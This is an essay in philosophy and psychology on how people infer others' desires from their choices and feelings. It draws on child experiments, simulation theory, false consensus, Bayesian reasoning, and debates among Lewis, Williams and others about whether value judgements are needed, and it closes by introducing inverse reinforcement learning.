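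Lili Ma and Fei Xu ran a better test, which Lucas and colleagues describe. Infants of 16 months watched an adult choose a boring toy six times. When she had passed over exciting toys that outnumbered the boring ones, 44 per cent of the infants later offered her a boring toy. When she had only boring toys to choose from, 9 per cent did. So infants at this age can already learn that someone has an unusual taste from what that person turns down.

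### What a choice reveals

Tamar Kushnir, Fei Xu and Henry Wellman (2010) tested whether children of three and four consider what else was available when they infer which toy someone likes. Each child watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box. Red discs made up all, half or 18 per cent of the toys in the box, and any others were blue flowers. The child then had to pick the toy Squirrel liked from three options: a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder. Over two rounds with different toys, children picked the kind Squirrel had taken an average of 0.96 times out of 2 when it was the only kind in the box, 1.29 times when it made up half, and 1.67 times when it made up 18 per cent. Guessing would have produced an average of 0.67.

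Squirrel took five red discs each time, but the children drew different conclusions depending on the box. If he had been grabbing toys at random, he would have been certain to get five red discs from the first box, but the chance would have been 1 in 32 with the second and about 1 in 5,300 with the third. By the same reasoning, eating eel reveals little about Karl's tastes if his hosts have served nothing else, but much more if he keeps choosing the one dish of eel on a table full of bread.

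Lucas and colleagues explain these inferences by supposing that children have a rough model of how people choose, and work backwards from the choice to the desire. In their model, borrowed from economics, a person takes option i with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σ exp(uⱼ)

where uᵢ is the utility of option i and the sum covers everything on offer. If one toy is worth 1 more than the only other toy, the person picks it about 73 per cent of the time. If it is worth 2 more, they pick it about 88 per cent of the time. To infer what someone wants, the child in effect considers many possible sets of utilities and asks how probable each would have made the choices she saw. She then combines the answers with what she already thought people liked.

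The model implies that consistency matters more than the number of times someone picks a thing. In an experiment by Jane Hu and colleagues, unpublished when Lucas and colleagues described it, 31 preschoolers watched a puppet choose toy A over toy C all five times, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet had picked B more times than A, but 86 per cent of the children said it preferred A.

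Adults seem to reason in a similar way. Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp (2017) asked people to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. A model that inferred preferences from choices predicted the rankings well. Inverse reinforcement learning programs, which infer a reward function from behaviour, use much the same idea.

But nobody in these experiments had to decide whether Squirrel liked the discs or merely believed that they brought good luck.

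### Using one's own mind as the model

People may be able to do this by using their own decision-making, without a theory of how people choose. Philosophers including Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed this idea, called simulation theory, in the 1980s. To predict whether Karl will eat the eel, the interpreter pretends to have his beliefs and desires. She sets aside her own dislike of eel, imagines having bad joints and believing in the cure, and decides what she would do, without acting on it. If she would eat the eel, she predicts that he will. To explain what he has already done, she imagines having different desires until one leads her to choose the same act.

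In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon argues that the interpreter starts with her own desires to arrive at the pretended ones. She first projects her outlook onto the other person, then corrects it until she has projected herself into theirs. For example, an observer expects a man to walk round a puddle in his path because she would do so herself, and she doesn't consider whether he minds getting wet. Gordon doubts that people learn this by watching others deal with puddles. When asked whether a sprinter would go round a puddle during a race, most people have no statistics to consult, and they weigh their own desire to win against their own desire for dry feet.

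Gordon argues that starting from oneself saves effort. The brain can use the information it already has about what is attractive or frightening and add only the exceptions. He compares this to video compression, which saves space by storing only what has changed from one frame to the next. People leave out some of their own states from the start, since a person with a toothache doesn't expect everyone else to have one. With experience, they also learn to correct in advance for some differences, such as someone's job or culture.

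The procedure makes more sense for beliefs than for desires. An interpreter who can see a puddle has good reason to think that Karl believes it is there, because beliefs are supposed to match the facts. Schuenemann et al. point out that attributing desires doesn't require such a match. The interpreter can't infer whether Karl wants the eel from seeing it on the table, so she has little except her own taste to start from.

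Interpreters also need a prompt to correct themselves, which on Gordon's account is often a failed prediction. But an interpreter who would eat the eel out of politeness correctly predicts that Karl will eat it too, so she has no reason to revise her view that he dislikes it. An unusual desire can go unnoticed for years if the person acts as anyone would for ordinary reasons.

### Cold coffee and salad

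An interpreter can also misread someone's desires because she would never think of certain facts about that person's life. In *What is It Like to Have a Crappy Imagination*, Arpaly gives the example of a poor child in America who fails a course because her parents can't afford crayons. A teacher from a richer family could easily imagine being poor without thinking of crayons, and conclude that the child doesn't want to do her homework.

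Another kind of failure is what Arpaly calls "runaway simulation", in which an interpreter first guesses that others would feel as she does, then holds on to that guess against the evidence. For decades, Arpaly believed that anyone who claimed to be full after a salad was lying or self-deceived. Someone who can't imagine being full after a salad has to find another reason why her guest refuses more food, such as vanity, a dislike of owing favours or impatience to leave. A charitable interpreter can misread Karl in the same way.

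Such mistakes needn't come from wishful thinking. Arpaly stays up until dawn in summer, and when guests yawn at midnight she suspects she has bored them, though she would much rather believe they are tired. In more serious cases, people accuse a depressed spouse of faking because they can't imagine being so miserable without a reason. Unusual people make the same mistake about everyone else. Arpaly knew someone who never felt hunger and was astonished that her family wanted three meals a day.

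Basic desires are especially hard to imagine because they affect what a person notices. Arpaly loves owls, and has noticed that the word "knowledge" contains "owl". Someone who only pretends to love owls would probably miss it. So even if the interpreter correctly supposes that Karl loves eel, she may have little idea of what he will do about it, because he may have noticed things she hasn't, such as which neighbours own eel traps.

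Arpaly's cases are anecdotes, so they don't show how often simulation fails. In *imagining motives* (2019), Morton suspects that people are much worse at imagining motives than they think, but admits having no solid psychological evidence for this. He does mention that surveys contradict the expectation that victims of violent crime will generally want retribution. In everyday life, people can check a guess about someone's motives by dealing with them and seeing whether they behave as expected. Morton points out that a judge or juror usually can't, because court rules forbid such contact for the sake of fairness.

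### How much adults project

In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around a campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated on average that about 62 per cent of other students would agree too, while those who refused estimated that about 33 per cent would. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect.

Diana Tamir and Jason Mitchell (2013) tested whether people judge someone else's attitudes by starting from their own and then adjusting. Participants reported their own attitudes and judged another person's. If people adjust step by step, they should take longer to reach an answer that is further from their own. Tamir and Mitchell found this pattern only when the other person seemed similar to the participant, so participants may have relied on something else, such as a stereotype, to judge dissimilar people.

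If Karl grew up next door to an interpreter who dislikes eels, she is likely to start from her own tastes because he seems so like her, and may find it hard to believe that he enjoys eating them. She might more readily believe this of a foreigner in unfamiliar clothes if her stereotype of his country includes eating eels.

Adults may also expect others to respond to evidence as they do. In *An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation*, Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues (2024) showed 232 adults six dialogues, each containing a questionable argument. Some participants rated how convinced they were, and others rated how convinced a person in the dialogue should be. The two groups' average ratings were 46 and 47 out of 100. Madsen and colleagues see this as support for a principle of charity, but the evidence is limited. They asked how convinced the other person *should* be,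 so the answers don't show how convinced participants expected that person to be. And because they compared two groups, they couldn't tell whether any individual was projecting. If half of the people rated an argument at 20 and thought others should rate it at 70, while the other half did the reverse, the averages would still match.

Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments to test whether deliberately taking another person's perspective helps people understand that person. They told some participants to adopt the other person's perspective before guessing, for example, whether a smile was genuine or which activities their spouse would prefer. The instructions made people rely less on their own views, but they didn't make the guesses more accurate, and overall may have made them slightly worse. In the last experiment, participants became more accurate when they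 could talk to the other person first. Asking a friend whether he likes eel is therefore probably better than spending longer imagining his life, provided that the person asking believes the answer.

### One's own taste as a sample of one

Projection can still be a sensible way to guess. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that a person's own taste is evidence about other people's, because that person is a member of the population too. Suppose the interpreter has no idea what share p of people like a certain food, and treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally probable. Then she tastes it and likes it. If she regards herself as a random member of the population, the probability that she would like it is p, so high values of p now become more probable than low ones. By Bayes's theorem, the new probability density is 2p, and the share she should expect is

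∫ p × 2p dp = 2/3

with the integral running from 0 to 1. If she had disliked the food, she should expect one third of people to like it. The students with the advertising boards gave estimates very close to these figures, though they may have reached them by a quite different route. Stephen Hoch had found in 1987 that people predicting the attitudes of others would often have been more accurate if they had projected more.

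Estimating other people's tastes from one's own helps on average but misleads some people. Suppose, for example, that 10 per cent of people like raw eel and everybody has to estimate this percentage from their own taste alone.

| | Share of people | Estimate | Error when projecting | Error when guessing 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike eel | 90% | 33% | 23 points | 40 points |
| Like eel | 10% | 67% | 57 points | 40 points |

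Projecting reduces the average error from 40 points to about 27, but only people with the common taste benefit. Eel-lovers would have guessed more accurately by ignoring their own taste. Similarly, an interpreter who dislikes eel and assumes that each person she meets does too will be right nine times out of ten, but wrong about everyone who shares Karl's taste for eel.

She can improve her estimate of the percentage by asking more people. If k out of n people like eel, counting herself, the same reasoning gives an expected share of (k + 1) / (n + 2), so her own taste counts no more than anyone else's. But better statistics about other people can make it harder for her to recognise that Karl loves eel. Suppose she asks enough people to conclude that only 1 in 100 loves eel, and Karl then takes eel five times running from a table where half the dishes are eel. Suppose also that eel-lovers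 always take eel and everyone else takes whatever is nearest. Karl's choices are then 32 times as probable if he loves eel as if he doesn't. If she had relied on her own taste alone, she would have started with a probability of one third that he loves eel and would now be about 94 per cent sure, but starting from 1 in 100, she should be only about 24 per cent sure.

Her caution is reasonable, since most people who take eel five times from such a table do so by chance. If only 18 per cent of the dishes were eel, as with Squirrel's discs, the same five choices would make her about 98 per cent sure, even if she started from a probability of 1 in 100. But this calculation leaves out people who eat eel to help their joints and would also search the table for it.

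## Whether value judgements can be avoided

To allow for those people, the interpreter has to assume something about how often people eat eel for its taste and how often for their joints. She might learn this from a survey. But several philosophers have thought that an interpreter must at some point go beyond how common desires are and make a value judgement, meaning a judgement about which desires are reasonable or worth having. The argument for this has four steps.

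1. Karl's behaviour, including what he would do given other evidence, fits several interpretations with different basic desires.
2. One of these interpretations is right.
3. Only a presumption about what people basically want can pick it out.
4. That presumption is a judgement about what is worth wanting.

If all four claims are true, an interpreter who refuses to judge other people's desires can't finish interpreting them, and two interpreters with opposed values may reach different accounts of the same man.

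Lewis's bubbles example supports the claim that behaviour fits several interpretations. But most of the rival interpretations differ in what Karl believes as well as in what he wants, and an interpreter can often reject a strange belief because nothing in Karl's life supports it. This requires her to judge his reasoning but not his desires. The argument that she must also judge his desires is strongest when the rival interpretations give him the same beliefs. In the example of Karl's bad knees, he will choose the same lunch whether he dreads having the disease or hopes he has it.

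### Mud and radios

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked whether a person could want just anything. She imagined someone saying that they wanted a saucer of mud, but not for anything. A listener who took this seriously would try to find out what was desirable about the mud, perhaps that it was a symbol or gave some kind of pleasure. Anscombe concluded that wanting something involves seeing some good in it. She thought a person could be wrong about whether the thing has the good feature he sees in it, but that the feature must really be a form of good.

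An interpreter who follows Anscombe therefore needs some idea of what counts as a form of good, though the list can be long. If Karl says that mud is cool and soft and that he likes putting his fingers in it, few people will still be puzzled. Much of the example's strangeness comes from how little Anscombe tells us about the person who wants the mud.

In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn argued against the view that a desire can make an act rational whatever the desire is for. He imagined being in an odd state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw that was off, but not to hear music or the news, or to get rid of the silence. He thought this state gave him no reason at all to turn on radios.

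An interpreter can investigate whether Quinn's man *wants* the radios to be on without deciding whether he has a reason. She can see whether he carries spare batteries, misses lunch to reach a radio, or asks someone else to press the switch when his hands are full. If he does all this, a basic desire for radios to be on explains his behaviour just as well as a love of eel explains Karl's. If he only reaches for radios he happens to pass, his behaviour seems more like a tic. Someone who thinks that every desire involves seeing some good may still refuse to call his state a desire, but she will need another name for it and will make the same predictions about what he will do.

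### Making a person as reasonable as possible

Robbie Williams gave the argument its strongest form in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), where he argues that values help determine what a person wants even if nobody is trying to find out. As he restated the theory in 2023, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that best rationalizes their dispositions to act, given their evidence. Rationalizing in this sense includes both structural rationality, which is consistency, and substantive rationality, which is responding to good reasons. An interpretation is therefore better if the evidence justifies the beliefs it attributes to the person, and if the person has good reasons for their acts, including moral ones. In his 2021 summary of the book, Williams treats facts about what is justified as a basic ingredient, added to the physical facts.

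Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, illustrates the theory with Sally, an ancestor of ours who has no language yet. An enemy throws a rock at her and she moves out of the way. On the natural reading, she believes that the rock is coming towards her and wants it to miss. On a perverse reading, she believes that it is flying away, wants it to hit her, and thinks that stepping aside will magically make it turn round. In another example, Sally picks a tomato, and the perverse reading is that she believes it is a chunk of mud and wants to eat mud.

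These examples don't show that anyone has to judge Sally's desires, because both perverse readings also give her absurd beliefs. She can see the tomato, so a rule that people mostly believe what they see would exclude the mud reading without any judgement about whether mud is worth eating.

Judgements about desires matter more when Williams considers how strong the desires are. He slightly prefers granary bread to white. Behaviour alone might allow an interpretation on which he prefers granary to white as strongly as he prefers sitting in a warm room to dying under torture. Nobody should care that much about bread, so on his theory an interpretation with more proportionate desires is better. In the case of Karl's knees, the two readings give him the same beliefs, but a disease isn't worth having for its own sake, so on Williams's theory Karl doesn't hope for it, other things being equal.

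On this theory, an interpreter can usually attribute an unusual desire correctly if it shows in behaviour. Williams puts structural rationality first and uses substantive rationality mostly to break ties, so Quinn's man can count as wanting radios to be on, however pointless that is, if no other interpretation fits what he does. The theory gives the wrong result for some unusual desires that never show in behaviour. If Karl really did hope for the disease, and had no reason to, the theory would imply that he dreads it as others do.

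On Williams's theory, Karl's desires depend on what reasons there are, not on what an interpreter thinks they are. So when two interpreters' opposed values lead them to interpret him differently, they can't both be right. But the theory doesn't imply that an interpreter should assume the best of people. In his blog posts *Maximizing similarity and charity*, Williams credits Elliott with a case that shows why. Suppose what an interpreter knows about Karl fits two complete patterns of perception and intention. The correct interpretation would be flattering if the first pattern were Karl's and unflattering if the second were. The theory doesn't make the flattering pattern more likely. The interpreter could accept that values help determine what Karl wants and still use surveys to guess what he wants.

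But an interpreter who applies the theory directly needs a view about reasons, and interpreters may hold very different ones. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, quotes the philosopher Sharon Street's example of people who think that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. An interpreter who agreed with them would find Karl's screaming perfectly reasonable. Dogramaci argues that rival moral communities may not contradict each other, because they may use "wrong" for different concepts, and he says that the discussion extends to other normative words. If "reasonable" also varies in this way, two interpreters could each apply their own concept correctly and get different results. Williams would then have to say which concept his theory uses.

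In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams argues that the concept of moral wrongness stays the same across communities with different opinions. He derives this from his theory of interpretation and assumptions about what is in fact right and wrong. Dogramaci disputes the derivation. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't help anyone avoid value judgements, because those assumptions are themselves value judgements.

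### From shared values to objective ones

The philosopher Robert Myers has drawn an argument for objective values from Davidson's work. Objective values here are truths about what is worth wanting that don't depend on what anyone wants. The argument extends Davidson's view of belief, which holds that a person can be wrong about something only if he is right about a good deal else. Suppose someone claims that Karl believes eels have feathers, nest in trees and hatch from lumps of coal. If Karl has no true beliefs about eels as well, it is hard to see why these beliefs are about eels at all.

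If desires and values work in the same way, an interpreter can recognise that Karl wants comfort only by finding many other values of his that she can make sense of alongside it. He can be mistaken in some of his values only if most of them are right. And if most people's basic values must be right, there must be something they are right about.

One doubt about this argument is whether desires depend on one another as beliefs do. Karl's beliefs about eels support each other, but his taste for eel could be independent of his other desires. Even if he shared no other taste in food with the interpreter, she could tell that he wants eel from what he believes is on the plate and where he puts his fork. Another doubt is whether agreement shows objectivity. People may all want warmth because they have similar bodies, which would explain their agreement without any truth about what is worth wanting.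 Myers thinks Davidson had plausible replies to many such doubts, though Davidson didn't always work them out carefully.

Even if the argument succeeds, it has little bearing on Karl's lunch. It would show only that most of a person's basic values must be sound. Someone could meet that condition and still love eel, and probably also have a few odd desires about radios.

### Leaving some desires unsettled

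An interpreter could deny that one of the rival interpretations must be right. In the Imperfect Cognitions interview, Williams said his first instinct was to look for a missing constraint that would rule out the crazy interpretations. He said one could instead accept that what people think and want is less definite than it seems, and that anyone who objects needs to explain what definite contents are for.

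Lewis was willing to leave many questions open. Elliott quotes him as saying that it isn't worth settling countless puzzles in advance when most will never arise. Common sense is an everyday tool for explaining and predicting what people do, and it may not settle rare cases.

Williams mentions a rule similar to the more cautious of Lewis's two options for conflicting schemes. Under this rule, a person definitely has only the desires that all the correct interpretations attribute to him. Where they disagree, there is no fact of the matter. If every interpretation that fits attributes to Karl a liking for the taste of eel, he definitely likes it, however rare the liking is. Two interpreters with opposed values would agree about this and about which questions have no answer, because values play no part in the rule.

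But the rule also implies that if only fit counts, there is no fact about whether Karl hopes he has the disease, though he may reasonably feel that he knows the answer. It also implies that nobody can compare how strongly two people want things. Suppose Karl and the interpreter plan to exercise together. He prefers walking to running by 2, and she prefers running to walking by 5, so it seems that they should run. But if she multiplies all of Karl's utilities by 10, he will make exactly the same choices, yet he now prefers walking by 20, so it seems that they should walk.

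Many economists and philosophers accept that such comparisons make no sense. Williams doesn't, and his example is a good reason to hesitate. Friends compare how much they mind things whenever they decide what to do together, and these comparisons seem to make sense. We can easily accept that there is no fact about whether Karl's preference for walking is 2 or 2.1. But it would be strange to look only at his choices and conclude that there is no fact about whether he wants to be ill.

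### Feelings

The argument's third claim is that only a presumption about basic desires can select the right interpretation, but an interpreter with more facts may not need such a presumption. Williams's *Reply to Critics* (2021) describes a similar choice about how concepts get their meanings: give a richer account of perception and similar states, or stay with thinner facts and rely on substantive rationality "to finish the job". Williams preferred the thinner facts in 2021, but by 2023 he had added feelings to them.

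Williams had found a case that his earlier theory got wrong. Bob hates running, and hates most other things more. His near-double, Bob*, loves running and loves most other things a little less. With invented numbers, their desires might look like this:

| | Bob | Bob's double |
|---|---|---|
| Running | −2 | 8 |
| Watching television | −5 | 5 |
| Seeing friends | −6 | 4 |

The double's figures are all 10 higher, so the two men make the same choices. They have also seen and heard the same things all their lives, and their acts have had the same results, so they seem to have the same reasons to believe and want things. If the correct interpretation is the most reasonable one, it should attribute the same desires to both men, even though one is miserable and the other is enjoying himself.

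On the usual view in decision theory, the difference between the columns means nothing, because the zero on a utility scale is arbitrary. Williams gives it a meaning. Bob's experiences are unpleasant and his double's are pleasant, so he adds the pleasantness or unpleasantness of people's feelings to the facts that an interpretation has to make sense of. He then proposes a requirement of rationality that links feeling and desire. A person should have a pleasant or unpleasant feeling about believing something only if he has a basic desire for or against it of the same strength. (Stated like this, the requirement runs only from feelings to desires, but Williams's examples apply it in both directions.)

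A person can meet this requirement by changing either his desires or his feelings, which matters when someone enjoys other people's suffering. Pautz had suggested that pleasant and unpleasant experiences give people reasons to want things, which might imply that a sadist has a reason to want others to suffer. Williams thinks the sadist has no such reason and should stop enjoying their suffering. Williams's everyday example is someone who wants honest comments on her work but feels annoyed by them. The annoyance doesn't give her a reason to stop wanting the comments, and she should try to relax instead.

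Williams treats the requirement as part of structural rationality, which is applied first, because it concerns how a person's states fit together. Bob's double is delighted by almost everything, so the correct interpretation attributes strong desires to him, even if they are stronger than running and television deserve. Williams concludes that substantive rationality shouldn't play the central part in fixing desires, since it gives the wrong result here, and he uses it only to settle what is left. This is a considerable concession, because Williams had made the best case that interpretation depends on values.

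The interpreter can also use Karl's feelings to decide whether he hopes for the disease. Suppose a scan shows that he has only a strain. If he is relieved, he dreaded the disease, and if his mood drops, he may have wanted it. The interpreter should check whether he had been looking forward to a month off work, which would make the desire derived. But she doesn't have to ask whether a disease is worth having. If he is glad whenever rain falls on slate because he loves the smell, she can accept that too. Another interpreter who thinks such pleasures waste a life should agree with her about what Karl wants if they agree about how he feels.

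Observers may disagree about what a person feels, because they have to judge it from faces, voices and reports, and a person with unusual desires may also show his feelings unusually. Williams also assumes that everyone's feelings fall within one common range, which he takes from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's two scales of pleasantness and arousal. Without some such assumption, he couldn't compare Bob with anyone else.

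Feelings can also be out of proportion to desires. Williams discusses Sally, here a modern campaigner against climate change, who feels about as bad when someone pushes in front of her in a queue as when she thinks about the climate. He says this is partly because she could do something about the queue at once, which makes her upset sharper, but he accepts that she is otherwise being irrational. An interpreter therefore can't judge the strength of Sally's desires from her feelings alone, and also has to consider how Sally spends her time and money.

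Feelings don't rule out Lewis's bubble interpretations either. When Karl catches the flying banknotes, he is pleased about something, but an interpreter who thinks he believes only in a world a few hundred miles across will say that he is pleased to be rich in that world. The feeling belongs to an inner state, and the interpreters disagree about what that state represents.

### Rewards and functions

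In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder looked for desires in the brain's reward system. On his theory, Karl wants something for its own sake if his brain treats it as a reward, which means using the thought or perception of it to drive a certain kind of learning. Neuroscientists connect this learning with the chemical dopamine. Very roughly, the signal measures how much better things have turned out than the person expected:

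signal = reward received − reward expected

Suppose eel is worth 6 to Karl. The first time a bell rings and eel follows, he expected nothing, so the signal when the eel arrives is 6 − 0 = 6. After many lunches he expects eel as soon as he hears the bell. The signal now comes at the bell, and it is 6 − 6 = 0 when the eel arrives. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded this kind of shift in monkeys that were learning when to expect juice. An observer with a brain scanner could therefore wrongly conclude that Karl had lost interest in eel and come to like bells instead. She has to work out which event led him to value the others.

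On Schroeder's theory, a rare desire is as real as a common one. If a radio turning on works as a reward for Quinn's man, he wants it to be on. Two interpreters with opposed values would agree if they had the same brain recordings and both accepted the theory. But they would first need to know what the active parts of Karl's brain represent, for instance whether the reward is the taste of eel or its texture. That requires another theory, because Schroeder's explains what makes a state a desire but not what the desire is for.

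Biological functions might offer a way to identify desires without making value judgements. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, who developed this approach in the 1980s, hold roughly that a desire is for whatever result it has the biological function of bringing about. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts survived by doing so, and it keeps that function even when it fails. Similarly, thirst has the function of getting people to water. We can identify these functions without judging that blood or water is worth having.

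A desire that nobody has had before causes a difficulty, because it can't have helped anyone's ancestors. Millikan answers that new states can get their functions from older mechanisms. A chameleon on a patterned carpet may take on colours that no chameleon has ever had, but those colours have the function of matching the carpet, because the mechanism that produces them has the function of matching the animal to whatever it is sitting on. In the same way, a general mechanism for forming desires might give Karl's love of wet slate its own goal. Someone would still have to explain how the mechanism pairs brain states with goals, and whether it was working properly when it produced this desire. Calling the desire a malfunction would be a claim about history, not a criticism of Karl, and the interpreter would also have to avoid concluding that he doesn't really want the slate.

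Williams uses biological functions to explain perception and the control of movement, but he doubts that the simple account extends to desire. In his summary, Harry wants world peace and doesn't get it because his influence is limited, though nothing in him is broken. *Reply to Critics* adds a difficulty about interpretations on which Sally cares only about what happens inside a bubble. If the bubble includes everywhere that she and all her ancestors have ever acted, natural selection has never favoured people who cared about the wider world over people who cared only about the bubble. Williams therefore suspects that we can't use functions to distinguish these two kinds of desire.

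Facts beyond behaviour therefore settle many questions, including the case that seemed to require a judgement about illness. The questions they leave open are mostly about how a person thinks of things that neither he nor his ancestors could ever affect. An interpreter who insists on answering those, or who has no scanner and can't read Karl's face, still needs a presumption, but it may not have to be a value judgement.

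### What most people want

The interpreter might presume that Karl wants what most people want, but somebody must already have interpreted those people. Williams says that charity may have shaped the earlier interpretations that people generalise from.

Suppose that 100 people on the marsh eat eel, each either for the taste or for a cure, and that their behaviour so far fits both motives equally well. An interpreter who assumes that 10 per cent of eel-eaters like the taste will give each person a 10 per cent chance of liking it, and so will estimate that 10 of the 100 do. Another who assumes 90 per cent will estimate 90. Both have observed 100 people, but their estimates only repeat their starting assumptions because the behaviour gives no evidence about which motive is more common.

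Then a doctor picks 25 of the eaters at random and convinces them that eel cures nothing. Twenty keep eating and five stop. If the taste and the cure are the only motives, the interpreters now know about these 25 and have to guess about only 75. The new share is

(20 + 75*p*) / 100

An interpreter who starts by assuming 10 per cent gets 27.5 per cent. If she uses that as her new assumption and counts again, she gets about 41 per cent. Her rival starts from 90 per cent and gets 87.5, then about 86. If they keep going, both approach 80 per cent, which is the share among the people the doctor spoke to.

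Statistics about what people want need not depend on interpreters' initial assumptions, provided that some of the people studied were in situations where different motives led to different behaviour. Two interpreters who hate each other's values could still agree that 80 per cent of people have a particular desire. Both will be slow to recognise a rare desire, even a harmless one, because they give it a low probability, but this doesn't imply disapproval.

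The method doesn't help when no test separates the readings for anyone. It also can't answer Lewis's question of what makes it true that people have the desires they do, since it takes many of those desires for granted. Interpreting everyone at once, and choosing the interpretation on which people are most alike, wouldn't rule out that everyone cares only about a bubble, because people could be just as alike in that case.

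### What the interpreter wants

The interpreter could instead use the crude version of Charity to break ties: of the interpretations that fit Karl's behaviour, she would choose the one that makes him most like herself. She doesn't need to approve of her own desires to do this. For example, she may wish she didn't want a cigarette but still expect Karl to want one.

In his blog posts, Williams points out that this rule is reliable if the interpreter and subject are similar enough, just as assuming the worst would be reliable among malicious liars. He warns against extending rules that work for people to organisations or AI systems, which may be built quite differently. The same caution applies to an unusual person, although they differ less from the interpreter.

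For a while, Williams hoped to get a theory of what desires are from this rule, but he then saw a problem with the idea. He had imagined an ideal interpreter who knows everything and is a saint. If she interprets everybody as being as much like herself as the facts allow, she will credit them with as much knowledge and goodness as possible, which is close to what he had argued for in his book. But people can use themselves as a guide to one another because they share flaws as well as virtues, and a saint who knows everything isn't typical of humanity. She should compare Karl with a more representative person instead.

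But then the answer depends on who the interpreter is. Suppose two readings of Karl still fit after every test: he badly wants a certain fly on Alpha Centauri to live, or he doesn't care. By this rule, an interpreter who loves flies should choose the first reading, and one who is indifferent to them should choose the second. One could say that what Karl wants is relative to who is asking, which Williams calls disappointing, or that there is no fact about what he wants. Using a typical human being as the standard means asking again what people commonly want.

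Of the substitutes for a value judgement, presuming that people share the interpreter's desires treats unusual people worst. When this rule affects the interpretation, it leads the interpreter to explain away a harmless rare desire unless she shares it, in which case she will attribute it to everyone. Two interpreters with opposed values will also disagree in the cases where they most need help.

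Simulation may not be free of value judgements either, if the interpreter works by imagining what she would decide in Karl's place. The philosopher Allan Gibbard has argued that to judge what someone ought to do is, roughly, to plan what to do if one were in exactly that person's position. Williams, in *Mindreading Simulation and Interpretation*, uses work on this link to connect simulation with his theory that the correct interpretation makes people as reasonable as possible. If Gibbard is right, an interpreter who decides on Karl's behalf what to do about the eel has also judged what he ought to do. She can avoid this by predicting her choice instead of making it, since she may know that she would take a third helping in Karl's place even though she shouldn't.

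### Simple desires

Lewis's 1983 paper on natural properties suggests a presumption that doesn't depend on anybody's tastes. Natural properties, such as mass and charge, mark real similarities between things, while less natural ones group dissimilar things together and take longer to define. An interpreter who presumes that people's beliefs and desires are mostly about the more natural properties can reject the hypothesis that someone cares about wealth within 300 miles and about nothing if the world is any bigger. That desire takes longer to describe than a desire for wealth.

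Two interpreters with opposed values should agree about how simple a desire is, provided that they agree about which properties are natural. A presumption in favour of simple desires is fair to unusual people, since most rare desires are as simple as common ones. Wanting a saucer of mud is as simple as wanting a bowl of soup, and wanting a radio to be on is easy to describe. But this also means that the presumption can't do everything that Lewis wanted. Elliott counts naturalness as just one of three kinds of limit that Lewis placed on interpretation. The other two concern what people find credible before they have any evidence, and what they basically want. Lewis's saucer of mud example falls under the limit on basic desires, so he evidently didn't think that simplicity would rule it out.

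Simplicity can also mislead an interpreter. An account of Karl that leaves out his hope for the disease is shorter, but it is false if he does have that hope.

In *Reply to Critics*, Williams gives a different reason for preferring natural properties. He says that bizarre properties don't figure in good explanations, so an interpreter who attributes thoughts about them to Karl portrays him as worse at learning from his evidence. Karl uses the same concept of an eel when he believes that there is one on his plate and when he wants to eat it, so this preference limits his desires as well as his beliefs. Someone could accept it as a standard of good reasoning without any opinion about what is worth wanting. But it still allows Karl to combine ordinary concepts into a patchwork desire, such as a wish to live to an even age if he was born on a Monday.

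Siantonas (2023) also proposes that the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which they are best disposed to know things. That could rule out the interpretation that Sally takes tomatoes for mud. But where two interpretations give Karl the same beliefs and the same ability to learn, as with his knees, it is hard to see how a standard based on knowledge could settle which is correct by itself.

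### Using standards without endorsing them

Lewis had another reply to the claim that an interpreter's presumption must be a value judgement. In a 1993 letter quoted by Elliott, Lewis described common-sense psychology as a two-step procedure for predicting behaviour. The first step is to distinguish the more rational from the less rational, a distinction Lewis insisted was "descriptive!", and the second is to predict that people will be rational to some modest degree.

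People often use standards they don't share to predict behaviour. Suppose that in Karl's village it is shameful to refuse food from a widow. An interpreter who thinks this is silly can still predict that Karl will accept some. She can treat reasonable desires in the same way. She picks a standard by which, for example, wanting company is reasonable and wanting a saucer of mud isn't, and predicts that most people's desires are mostly reasonable by that standard. If her predictions keep failing, she changes the standard, whatever she thinks people should want. A programmer can take the same approach when giving a preference-learning program what Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann call "normative assumptions".

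This seems right about how to find out what people want. It also allows for harmless rare desires because, as Elliott stresses, Lewis never said that an interpreter should make people out to be as rational as possible. Even if Karl loves the smell of wet slate, the prediction that few people want such things is still true.

The difficulty comes when the interpreter has to apply a standard that nobody has written down. She may not know whether wanting the smell of wet slate is like wanting the smell of roses, which she counts as reasonable, or like wanting mud. John McDowell argued in 1981 that an outsider may be unable to see how people will extend an evaluative word to new cases unless she at least understands from the inside what they care about. If she relies on her own sense of what is attractive, her values again affect the interpretation, and an interpreter with opposed values may classify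 the new desire differently. The two can often settle the disagreement by checking whose classification better predicts what strangers do, but they have no way to settle it if the classification makes no difference to what anyone does or feels.

Lewis could also use the descriptive reply in explaining what desires are. If the common-sense theory that defines them includes standards of reasonableness, a philosopher can report those standards without endorsing them. But then people with a different common-sense theory, who thought it perfectly reasonable to want mud and very odd to want company, might mean something slightly different by "desire". Williams can't make the same reply for the part of his theory that depends on substantive rationality, because on his view the reasons that help determine what Karl wants are the reasons there really are, and reporting which reasons people recognise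 would not be enough to identify them.

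## Learning preferences by algorithm from a person who makes mistakes

A computer program has no built-in sense of what is attractive, so a programmer who wants it to learn Karl's preferences has to spell out every standard it uses. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and the program finds behaviour that earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal or nearly optimal.

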